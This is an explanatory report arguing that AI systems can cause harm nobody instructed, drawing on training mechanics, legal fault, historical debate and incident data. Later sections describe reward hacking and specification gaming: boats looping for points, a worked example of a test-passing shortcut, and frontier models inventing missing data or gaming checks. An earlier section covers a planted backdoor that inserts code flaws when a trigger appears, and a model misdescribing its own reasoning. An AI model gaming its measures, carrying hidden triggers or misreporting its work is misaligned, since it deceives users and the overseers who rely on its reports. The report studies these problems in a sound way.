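# Harm without intent: does AI do damage only when it is told to?

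## How trained AI differs from a written program

In this report, the programmed-behaviour view is the common belief that an AI system does only what people have instructed it to do, and so causes harm only when someone tells it to. An instruction here is any command, rule or request that a person gives the system, in code or in ordinary words. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer, someone who holds this view will assume that an employee typed in the wrong policy or that the customer talked the chatbot into it.

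The view that AI does only what it is told appears in published articles. Hostinger, a web-hosting company, says in *AI myths busted* that AI systems "behave the way they're programmed by human experts". TechRadar's *5 common myths about AI tools, debunked* says models are limited to what they have "been trained to do or told to do", as if training a model were much the same as telling it what to do.

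Many people seem to think of AI as a written program. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra reanalysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). A third of respondents thought that AI learned to write because programmers wrote down rules for it. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better. The poll did not ask about harm, so it does not show how many people also believe that AI does damage only when told to.

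Most software does more or less what it is told. A payroll program, for example, deducts tax at the rate somebody entered. This is less true of systems whose behaviour comes from training.

### A written filter and a trained one

An engineer can write a spam filter by hand as a list of rules, such as one that moves any message containing "lottery winner" or "wire transfer" to the junk folder. Such a filter can still do damage that nobody wanted. If a solicitor's message about a house purchase mentions a wire transfer, it goes to the junk folder too. But every decision follows from a rule that somebody wrote, so the engineer can find that rule, see why it applied and work out what it will do to the next message. Hand-written rules are hard to maintain, because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, they break as circumstances change and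 the clues interact. For example, the word "love" marks a favourable review unless "don't" comes before it, and the rules then need further exceptions.

In the more common method, an automatic procedure produces the rule. Engineers collect messages that people have already labelled as spam or not spam, and they choose what the filter will count in each one, such as words of a certain type. Each count has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the count points toward or away from spam. The filter multiplies the counts by their weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the label, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to make the loss smaller. Training is the repetition of this automatic adjustment, message after message, until the outputs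 score well on the chosen measure.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a single step. Their example sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but the arithmetic for spam is the same. One review contains 3 words from a list of positive words and 2 from a list of negative words, and its label is positive, which counts as 1. Both weights start at 0, and so does the bias, a third number that the classifier adds to every total. With nothing but zeros to work with, the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, a coin toss. The error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and each weight changes by this rule:

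new weight = old weight − (learning rate × error × count)

The learning rate, here 0.1, sets the size of the step. The weight for positive words therefore rises from 0 to 0.15, the weight for negative words from 0 to 0.10, and the bias to 0.05. The same review now gives a total of 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67, closer to the label than before.

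After one step, the second weight makes the classifier treat negative words as mild evidence of praise, because the only review so far was favourable and happened to contain two of them. Nobody wrote that rule or would have written it. Enough unfavourable reviews would make the weight negative, as expected in the textbook, but a training set of only favourable ones would not. People supplied the formula, the word lists, the learning rate and the labels, and the weights of 0.15 and 0.10 came from the data.

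The objective is the measure that training improves. In the example it is the loss, which training lowers. Other systems are trained to increase reward, clicks or user approval. Objectives are nearly always proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, and a proxy can improve without people getting what they want. For example, a mail company wants its customers to see the messages they care about. It cannot measure caring, so it trains its filter on clicks of the "junk" button. Some customers click that button to remove newsletters they once signed up for, so a filter that learns to match the clicks more closely may start to hide newsletters that other customers read.

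Modern systems use neural networks, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as many such classifiers stacked on top of each other, with billions of weights in the largest. In a network, training also produces the features, so engineers no longer choose what the system counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of image models whose first layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces. For the small classifier, the loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent will reach from any start, but a network's loss has many dips, and the procedure can settle in one that is not the deepest. Engineers start a network's weights at small random values, so the same code and data can yield different weights when the random start differs.

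### How developers make a chatbot

In the first stage, developers gather an enormous body of writing and train a network to predict each next word from the words before it. This is classification again, with every word in the vocabulary as a class, and it needs no human labels because the next word in the text is the right answer. The stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People write the training code and decide which pages to leave out. People also wrote the pages, though almost none of them had a chatbot in mind. No one specifies what the network should learn from the pages, whether that is grammar, chemistry or how an angry forum thread usually continues.

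Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a reward instead of to predict the next word. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. People write the problems and the check, but not the solutions or the working that leads to them. Any approach that passes earns the same reward, including approaches that the author of the check never thought of.

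No automatic check exists for tact or good advice, so developers also use reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human judgements. Raters compare answers and mark the better one. Developers often train a second model to predict those marks, then use its predictions to score far more answers than the raters could read. People write the guidelines for raters, the verdicts and often whole example answers for the model to imitate, but no one writes the general pattern that training extracts from thousands of separate verdicts. A rater may prefer an answer because it is right or because it is agreeable, and the mark is the same in both cases.

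A chatbot receives instructions in the everyday sense only when it is in use. The company places standing text before each conversation, perhaps telling the model to keep its answers short and stick to the company's products, and the user adds a request. The company may also surround the model with conventional software, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. People write all of this, but the network generates the reply. It processes the prompt as more text, and its weights, fixed in the earlier stages, determine the output, whereas a computer carries out a line of code exactly as written. The output usually follows the instructions, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will.

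### Why engineers cannot read the behaviour off the weights

A developer's engineers can look up the exact value of any weight in a trained network, but it is hard to tell from the weights what the system will do. A single weight rarely has a meaning of its own, and even the individual units that the weights connect often respond to several unrelated ideas.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates how much work it takes to find out how a trained model produces its answers. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced some of the computation inside one of its models. They found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that approximated the answer and one that worked out the last digit. No one had programmed either path. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did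 not match the mechanism the researchers had found. In another test, they set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes ahead, and found that it did. Even with full access to the model's weights, the researchers needed hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words, and they saw only a fraction of the computation.

The tools have improved since, but the gap remains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one particular word, but the behaviour that matters for safety may unfold over thousands of words. A correct explanation can still leave out other paths to the same result. Even confirming a mechanism does not reliably let researchers control the model's behaviour, because a change that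 works on one model may fail on the next. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems rather than permanent barriers, which seems fair for such a young field.

Developers can test a model instead, and they do so extensively, but two models can give identical answers on every test while working differently inside. One may use a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails in cases the testers did not check. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment is not an example of unrequested harm, but it shows that a model can pass its tests and still have a serious flaw. Later work found that a simple detector could identify almost perfectly,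 from the model's internal activity, when the trigger was present.

Developers can predict with some confidence how a chatbot will handle most ordinary requests, and they know that some of its answers will be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, faulty code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and finds that existing techniques reduce these failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Developers cannot predict which conversations will produce them. They may therefore know about a risk without wanting the harm or knowing who will be harmed.

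### Degrees of fault

Lawyers have long had graded terms for that kind of situation. The standard American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It distinguishes four states of mind, which Justice Elena Kagan ranked from most to least blameworthy in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about reckless crimes that FindLaw reproduces. Conduct with no fault at all falls below the four. Kagan illustrated purpose and knowledge with examples of drivers, and drivers can illustrate the other two as well.

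| State of mind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | A driver steers at a hated neighbour in order to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, though he would prefer a clear road |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | A driver races down a street where she knows children are playing, and hits one |
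| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it | A driver looks down to change the radio station, misses a red light and hits a cyclist |
| No fault | The person took reasonable care | An attentive driver within the speed limit hits a child who darts out from behind a van |

Intent, in the broad sense common in civil law, covers the first two rows, which are acting to cause a result and acting while certain that it will follow. (The Code reserves "intentionally" for purpose.) Someone who asks "who told it to do that?" about an AI system is usually asking only about those two rows.

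Awareness separates recklessness from negligence. The racing driver knows of the danger, while the driver with the radio does not but should. Even for criminal negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Civil courts, which decide who pays for an injury, require only a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, whatever the defendant intended.

In the last row, the victim normally bears the loss, but the law makes exceptions. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove intent or carelessness, so a firm that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Similarly, in criminal law, the Code leaves room for statutes that impose "absolute liability" on people who were not at fault.

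## What "AI only does what it is programmed to do" can mean

Suppose a landlord installs a gas boiler and it leaks carbon monoxide into a tenant's flat. Everything the boiler did followed from its design, its installation and the gas supply. Nobody wanted it to leak, and the landlord may have to pay all the same. Most people can hold those three thoughts about a boiler without mixing them up. With AI they often use one sentence, "it only does what it is programmed to do", for three different claims:

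- The causal reading: every output of an AI system results from its code, its data and its input.
- The programmed-behaviour view: somebody instructed or wanted every harmful thing that an AI system does.
- The responsibility reading: some person or company is always answerable for the harm.

The causal reading is true. A chatbot's reply depends only on its weights, the prompt and the software around it, and the weights come only from training code, data and some random starting numbers. But the same is true of every machine, including those that fail dangerously, and it doesn't settle whether anyone intended the result.

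The programmed-behaviour view makes a much stronger claim. If it is right, an investigator could in principle trace every harmful act of an AI system to a person who asked for it or hoped for it, so one clear exception would refute the view.

The responsibility reading concerns who should answer for a harm, not how the harm came about. It could be true even if nobody wanted any of the AI accidents so far. A blasting firm, for example, is strictly liable for cracking its neighbours' walls even if it did not intend to. The reading could also be false, since the law sometimes leaves a loss with the victim.

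### From causes to orders

People tend to reach the programmed-behaviour view by way of the causal reading. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Everything an AI system does comes from what people put into it.
2. What people put into it is a set of instructions.
3. So everything it does, it does on instruction.
4. People give instructions in order to get what they want.
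5. So if an AI system does harm, somebody wanted the harm.

The first problem is the word "instructions" in step 2. Developers use many things to train a system that people would not ordinarily call instructions, such as millions of web pages, thousands of raters' verdicts and a formula for the loss. If the word covers all of these, the system does act only on instructions, but calling something an instruction no longer implies that anyone wanted the result, since whoever wrote a forum post in 2009 wanted nothing from a chatbot. Step 4 is doubtful even for instructions in the everyday sense, because the engineer who wrote the spam rule about wire transfers did not want it to catch a solicitor's message.

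People use the phrase loosely. In a TechRadar article, for example, Eric Hal Schwartz writes that models do only what people have trained or told them to do. A few paragraphs later, he warns that models absorb prejudice from their data however impartial the developers want them to be. The two statements are consistent only if "trained to do" includes things the trainers were trying to avoid.

The reasoning makes more sense to someone who misunderstands how chatbots work. Most of the Americans in the Searchlight Institute's poll thought that a chatbot either looks up its answers or follows a script. If either were true, a person would have written every harmful sentence a chatbot produces, and it would make sense to ask who. Using AI does not seem to correct such misunderstandings. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of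 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Yet when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea is older than electronic computers. Its first well-known statement dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of a paper about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In *Notes by the Translator*, the commentary she added, Lovelace wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, not discussing harm, and later readers added the word "only" to her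 claim. She also had in mind an engine that follows orders somebody has written out in full. The operator of such an engine may give it a wrong order, but everything it does corresponds to an order it was given.

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace directly in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He disputed the idea that a machine can never surprise anyone, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was often because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought the idea rested on the mistaken assumption that someone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Later in the paper, Turing discussed machines that learn. He expected their teachers to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them, which he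 thought made Lovelace's remark look strange.

Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in *The American Scholar*, defends Lovelace and rejects this reply. He objects that surprise is a sensation in the observer, and an unreliable one. An audience feels it when a magician makes an elephant vanish, and would feel it again if the trick failed and the elephant were still there. Halpern is right that a user's surprise does not prove that the computer has thought of anything. For the question of harm, though, we need to know the observer's state of mind, and surprise is fairly good evidence of that. A developer who is genuinely surprised by what a system did cannot have been aiming at it or certain that it would happen, though he may have been careless.

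By 1960 the argument was about danger. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) criticized the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wanted readers to reject this attitude "in its entirety".

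Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. Its programmer had given it a fixed list of factors to consider; Wiener's examples are the value of pieces gained and their mobility. From time to time the program reviewed the record of past games and worked out which weighting of the factors best matched the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. The film-review classifier gets its weights in much the same way. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from "the completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late, because machines act much faster than their owners can follow.

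Wiener's plainest example of damage does not require a machine that learns. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory follows a perfectly good instruction and causes a bankruptcy the owner did not ask for. Wiener had been making this point for a decade. The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes an article he drafted in 1949 for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. In the draft, he predicted that machines would do what people asked even when people should have asked for something else.

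Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had programmed the checkers player, did not think it had escaped his control. He replied in *Science* that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces in part. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

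As an account of causes, Samuel's argument is hard to fault, and he knew the program better than Wiener did. But the word "subsidiary" covers very different cases. Samuel only wanted his program to win at checkers, so he had no reason to mind if it calculated on its own that a sacrifice was worth making. The owner of the bottle factory wanted profit but specified output. By Samuel's reasoning, anything that follows from maximum output is a subsidiary intention of the owner's, even bankruptcy, which few people would call intended. Wiener's argument did not require a genie, since nothing in the factory has a will. The two men were largely arguing about different things.

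Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) attributed Wiener's later views to an "almost paranoid obsession" and called his fears "largely unjustified". By then, two more decades of mostly beneficial computing supported Samuel's position. He preferred a calmer 1952 paper in which Wiener had described the dangers of the machine as merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That description is reassuring about a robot uprising but less so about accidents, because they are the usual result of stupidity.

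### The best case for the view today

James Lewis, a technology-policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues in an article for CEPA that machines have no intent, only instructions, and that bad instructions lead to errors. Nobody says that a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign, and he sees no reason to talk differently about other AI. In his view, such talk shifts liability from the people who made the tool to the tool itself, which lets a company blame the AI instead of its own programming. He thinks it also misdirects policymakers, because the risks that AI poses to computer security come from old failings such as weak authentication and unpatched flaws. He wants safety standards for programming AI tools, which would give people a way to measure errors and assign liability for them.

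Halpern also explains why a machine may seem to decide for itself. A designer can put so many layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does that nobody, including the designer, can foresee how it will handle a particular situation. Onlookers then suppose that the robot is exercising judgement, much as a cinema audience sees motion in still photographs. Halpern holds that if a military robot kills the wrong person, the responsibility may lie with the programmer but never with the robot. It may instead lie with the commander, who knew that robots have no common sense and sent one into a situation that called for it.

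The worry about liability is serious. If "the AI did it" became an acceptable excuse, companies could profit from a system and deny responsibility for its accidents. But a company can be answerable for a harm that nobody wanted, and neither Lewis nor Halpern claims that somebody must have wanted it. Lewis writes of instructions that are "poorly written or not fully thought through". Halpern imagines a programmer who is horrified by what the robot has done, and says that robots will do what people have told them to do, "not necessarily what we want them to do". Both writers are defending the causal and responsibility readings, and they agree with Wiener that harm can happen without anyone wanting it.

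Lewis uses "intent" only for a machine that independently decides to act in its own interests, and he says this has not happened. Readers may disagree, but that matters little here, because a machine can cause harm that no person wanted without intending it.

Lewis's argument is weaker when he traces AI's mistakes to coding errors or to a lack of rules about how to write code. When a trained network misreads a stop sign, the code may contain no mistake. The fault may lie in the weights the network learned, or in photographs missing from its training data. The makers can still be to blame, for example because they tested too little. But an investigator who looks only for a coding error will not find one, and the company can then truthfully say that it miscoded nothing, which is very close to the excuse Lewis wants to take away from it.

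### What would count as a counterexample

A fair test of the programmed-behaviour view needs cases that its defenders could not easily explain away. Someone must have suffered real damage, such as an injury, a lost benefit or a false accusation, and not just seen odd behaviour in a laboratory. No developer, operator, user or attacker can have instructed or wanted the harmful behaviour. The evidence must also trace the cause to training or to the system's objective. This last condition excludes ordinary bugs, even though nobody wants those either, because a defender of the view can call a bug an instruction that a programmer got wrong. They can't give that reply when no programmer wrote the rule.

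*Turning Lemons into Reflux*, part of a guide to AI failures by the American research organisation MITRE, includes two cases that fail the test for different reasons. In one, an AI learned to identify cancerous skin lesions in photographs by looking for rulers, because only the photographs of cancerous lesions had rulers in them. Nobody wanted this, and the cause was the training data, but MITRE mentions no patient who came to harm. In the other, a computer system run by the state of Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 residents of fraud, with an error rate as high as 93%. The harm was serious, but training did not cause it. MITRE blames missing records and old data that the system could not convert, along with a lack of human supervision that let the problem run for over a year.

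A system for allocating health care offered more care to white patients than to equally sick black patients. Its training data reflected past spending, and less had been spent on black patients with the same level of need. MITRE introduces this and the other cases, all harms that nobody ordered, by remarking that some of the biggest challenges arise "when AI does exactly what it is programmed to do". The remark uses the causal reading of that phrase.

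It is harder to say whether anyone wanted the harm when people decide how to act on a system's output. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a testing company that used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on someone else's behalf. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. In a sense, people ordered all of these harms, but the staff meant to catch cheats, and Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software too much. She does not trace the software's errors to training, so the case is not a clear counterexample. It does suggest that human approval of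 a decision is weak evidence that anyone wanted the outcome.

Cases that pass the test can still differ in how much the people in charge knew or how much they had tried to prevent. The shop chatbot that promises a refund the shop does not offer can illustrate three grades of this difference.

| Grade | What people had done | The refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not instructed | Nobody asked for the behaviour, and nobody ruled it out | The company's standing text does not mention refunds, and the chatbot makes up an offer |
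| Instructed against | Somebody told the system not to do it | The standing text forbids promises of refunds, and the chatbot promises one anyway |
| Known and tolerated | Somebody found out about the behaviour and left the system running | A manager reads complaints about false offers and keeps the chatbot because sales are up |

Harm that somebody expressly forbade is the hardest kind for the programmed-behaviour view to explain, because the system did the opposite of what it was told. Known and tolerated harm is the easiest. The manager never asked for false offers, but after enough complaints he is practically certain that the chatbot will mislead another customer, and practical certainty counts as intent in the broad civil-law sense. Much therefore depends on when the manager learns of the problem. The same chatbot can move from the first row of the table to the last once he reads the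 complaints, even if nobody changes its instructions.

However, complaints do not always reveal the error. Hoffmann recounts how Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The agency and the vendor could have known, and probably should have, which suggests negligence more than toleration.

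### Is most AI harm intended?

A weaker claim is that people intend most of the harm AI does, even if they don't instruct all of it. This is a reasonable guess given the many reports of voice-cloning scams and fake pornography, and some collections of AI incidents allow a rough check.

Most of the figures come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. An early classification by intent on its website covers 100 incidents, and a later one applies categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository to 988. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort about 1,600 incidents from the same database. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 by how the harm came about.

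| Classification | Incidents | Unintentional | Intentional | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, early coding | 100 | 72 | 4 | 24 |
| AI Incident Database, MIT categories | 988 | 560 (57%) | 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
| Hoffmann, random sample | 200 | Most, including 89 linked to AI failures | A minority | Not given |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, tracker | About 1,600 | Not given | About half | Not given |

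Incident data increasingly fit the weaker claim. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that its classifier attributes to humans rather than AI. The most likely reason is that fakes have become easier to make. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have grown every year. Over the same period, the share of incidents that the Initiative attributes to a lack of capability or robustness in AI systems has fallen.

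All these figures describe what people reported, which may differ considerably from what happened. The database's editors collect cases by hand from the news, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites critics who say this limits what anyone can learn from the database about failures of implementation. Hoffmann expects journalists to favour striking stories. A faked video of a celebrity is news, but a scheduling system that gives café staff erratic hours usually isn't, so the database probably overstates the share of harm that is intentional. It also leaves out harms that build up slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines incidents as harm events, which excludes one of Hoffmann's examples, the gradual effect of AI companions on people's friendships.

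Hoffmann's own figures suggest otherwise. She describes intent as a spectrum and says many incidents result from negligence or reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to place a case on that spectrum, so she counted borderline cases as unintentional unless she had reason not to. Her figures therefore do not show that the people involved were blameless.

The MIT categories define intent by whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so a side effect that a company foresaw and regretted could count as intentional. They also record whether AI or a human was the main cause. In the classification of 988 incidents, AI is listed as the main cause of 699. Only 560 incidents are listed as unintentional and 12 as "other", so at least 127 must be both intentional and caused mainly by AI. It is not obvious whose intention is meant in those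 cases. The Initiative says its language model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study, and it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

A single entry in the database may cover one event or thousands. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending, covered more than 18,000 people and found that the algorithm wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In the database, this can count the same as a scam that robs one pensioner. A flaw in a widely used system recurs with every use, so a count of incidents may considerably understate unintentional harm, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

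On this evidence, intended and unintended harm each make up about half of the reported incidents, and the intended share is growing. The weaker claim may well be true of the past year or two, but that would not establish the programmed-behaviour view, which allows no exceptions. Not all of the 560 unintentional incidents are counterexamples to that view, however. In the early coding, only 41 of the 100 incidents had definitely caused harm, while 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Ordinary bugs or inattentive drivers will also have caused some of the unintentional incidents. A label that software assigns from news reports cannot establish whether training was the cause, so someone has to examine the individual case.

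## Meeting the stated goal while defeating its purpose

Training can go wrong even when the data are accurate and the code has no bugs. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores well on the stated measure by behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. People do this too. If a government ranks schools by their average exam mark, a headteacher can raise the average without improving anyone's learning by persuading weak pupils not to sit the exam.

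Let R be the proxy that training raises and U be what people want. For the school, R is the average mark and U is what the pupils know. For a chatbot, R might be the raters' verdicts and U the quality of the advice. Training adjusts a system's weights so that its behaviour gets a higher R on average. The calculation leaves out U, because developers who could calculate U would train on it instead. Often this does no harm, since the easiest way to raise R may be to do the job better. But some behaviours have a high R and a low U, and once a system starts to produce one of them, training strengthens that behaviour just as it would strengthen good work.

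In 2022 Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy for what people want is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour would raise the score on the proxy while giving people less of what they want. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, cites this result. The proof does not show that training will find the bad behaviour. Whether it does depends on what the system tries and how carefully people check the results.

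In most tasks nobody can measure U directly, so researchers estimate it with a second measure that the system cannot see. In *SpecBench*, a model writes a large program and can see some of the tests, while the researchers hide others. A program that does much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones probably passes the visible tests without doing the job. This can happen without any tampering, because the program's features may work in isolation but not together.

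### Two early cases

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the boat sped in circles collecting bonuses instead of completing the race. Points are a reasonable measure of how well a person races, because someone who starts a racing game usually means to race, but the system was trained only to earn points.

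The other case comes from artificial evolution, in which a computer scores many variants of a design, keeps the best and varies them again. Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' stories about this method in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some grew into tall, rigid towers that moved quickly while falling over.

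### How a rare shortcut takes over

A simplified example shows how training can turn a rare accident into a habit. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, and the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. Honest attempts pass 70% of the tests on average, so they earn 0.7. In 5% of attempts, the model stumbles on a shortcut that passes every test without producing a working program, and this earns 1.0. Assume that each update multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e (about 2.718) to the power of its reward. The odds of the shortcut, relative to honest work, then grow by the same factor every time:

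e^1.0 ÷ e^0.7 = e^0.3 ≈ 1.35

The shortcut starts at odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Twenty updates multiply this by e^6, which is about 403, so the odds rise to about 21 to 1. The model now takes the shortcut in about 95% of its attempts. If an honest attempt is really worth 0.7 to the company and a shortcut is worth nothing, the averages change as follows:

| Updates | Share of attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward (R) | Average real value (U) |
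|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 82.6% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 95.5% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

On the company's charts, this training looks very successful. No one asked for the shortcut, and it's possible that no one at the company knows it exists. Honest work becomes less common even though it is rewarded every time, because the shortcut earns a higher reward and only the difference between the two matters.

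By the same arithmetic, if better tests caught the shortcut often enough to cut its average reward to 0.6, its share would fall below 1% after 20 updates. Developers can therefore train away a shortcut that they know about and can detect, so the shortcuts that remain will mostly be those that nobody thought to check for.

Real training involves far more than two behaviours, and chance plays a larger part. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, includes figures from training data that resemble the first row of the table. The team had already closed the obvious loopholes in its programming tasks. Attempts that showed most of the suspicious behaviours it looked for, such as tampering with the tests, succeeded less often than average. But in 4.32% of attempts the model retrieved an existing solution, and these attempts succeeded 72.34% of the time,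 12.35% above the baseline. Training tends to amplify any behaviour that is rare but unusually successful. The figures show only a correlation, though, and the model may have found existing solutions mainly for easier problems.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on a miniature version of the boat race and found that a gap opened between R and U. The track is a grid of tiles, drawn in text. A model earns a reward for stepping onto certain tiles in the right direction, and the researchers keep a separate, hidden score for real progress around the track. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the two larger models earned a reward of about 22 by stepping on and off a single tile, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so.

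Completing laps would have earned these models more than twice as much reward, so they were not maximising R. They found the loop early and never happened to complete a lap, and training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Specification gaming can therefore be a bad habit that was rewarded early, and does not require a cunning system that will do anything for reward.

### Eight ways to score well

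*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is one of the broadest attempts to measure the problem. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out its working before it answers. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing the wrong thing. They count an action as a hack if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. This excludes ordinary mistakes that lose points and ingenious solutions that the users would welcome.

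| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Inventing an answer to the missing task and not mentioning the gap |
| Email assistant | Tell a user which emails to read | Hiding a message that recommends a rival email assistant more often than a similar message about another product |
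| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which are too few to meet a quota | Meeting the quota with an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy | Write code for a problem that has one faulty test | Passing every test, including the faulty one |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer earns the most points | Choosing the wrong answer |
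| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between an undesirable action with a high reward and a better one without | Choosing the undesirable action |

The researchers tested Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model gamed the task at least occasionally in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code that would check its work, which tested only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of a missing article.

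To find out whether training was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the later model from the earlier one with reinforcement learning on problems that included mathematics and programming. The later model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Increases of that size would raise a rate of 10% to between 13% and 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, which did not surprise the researchers because the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek R1.

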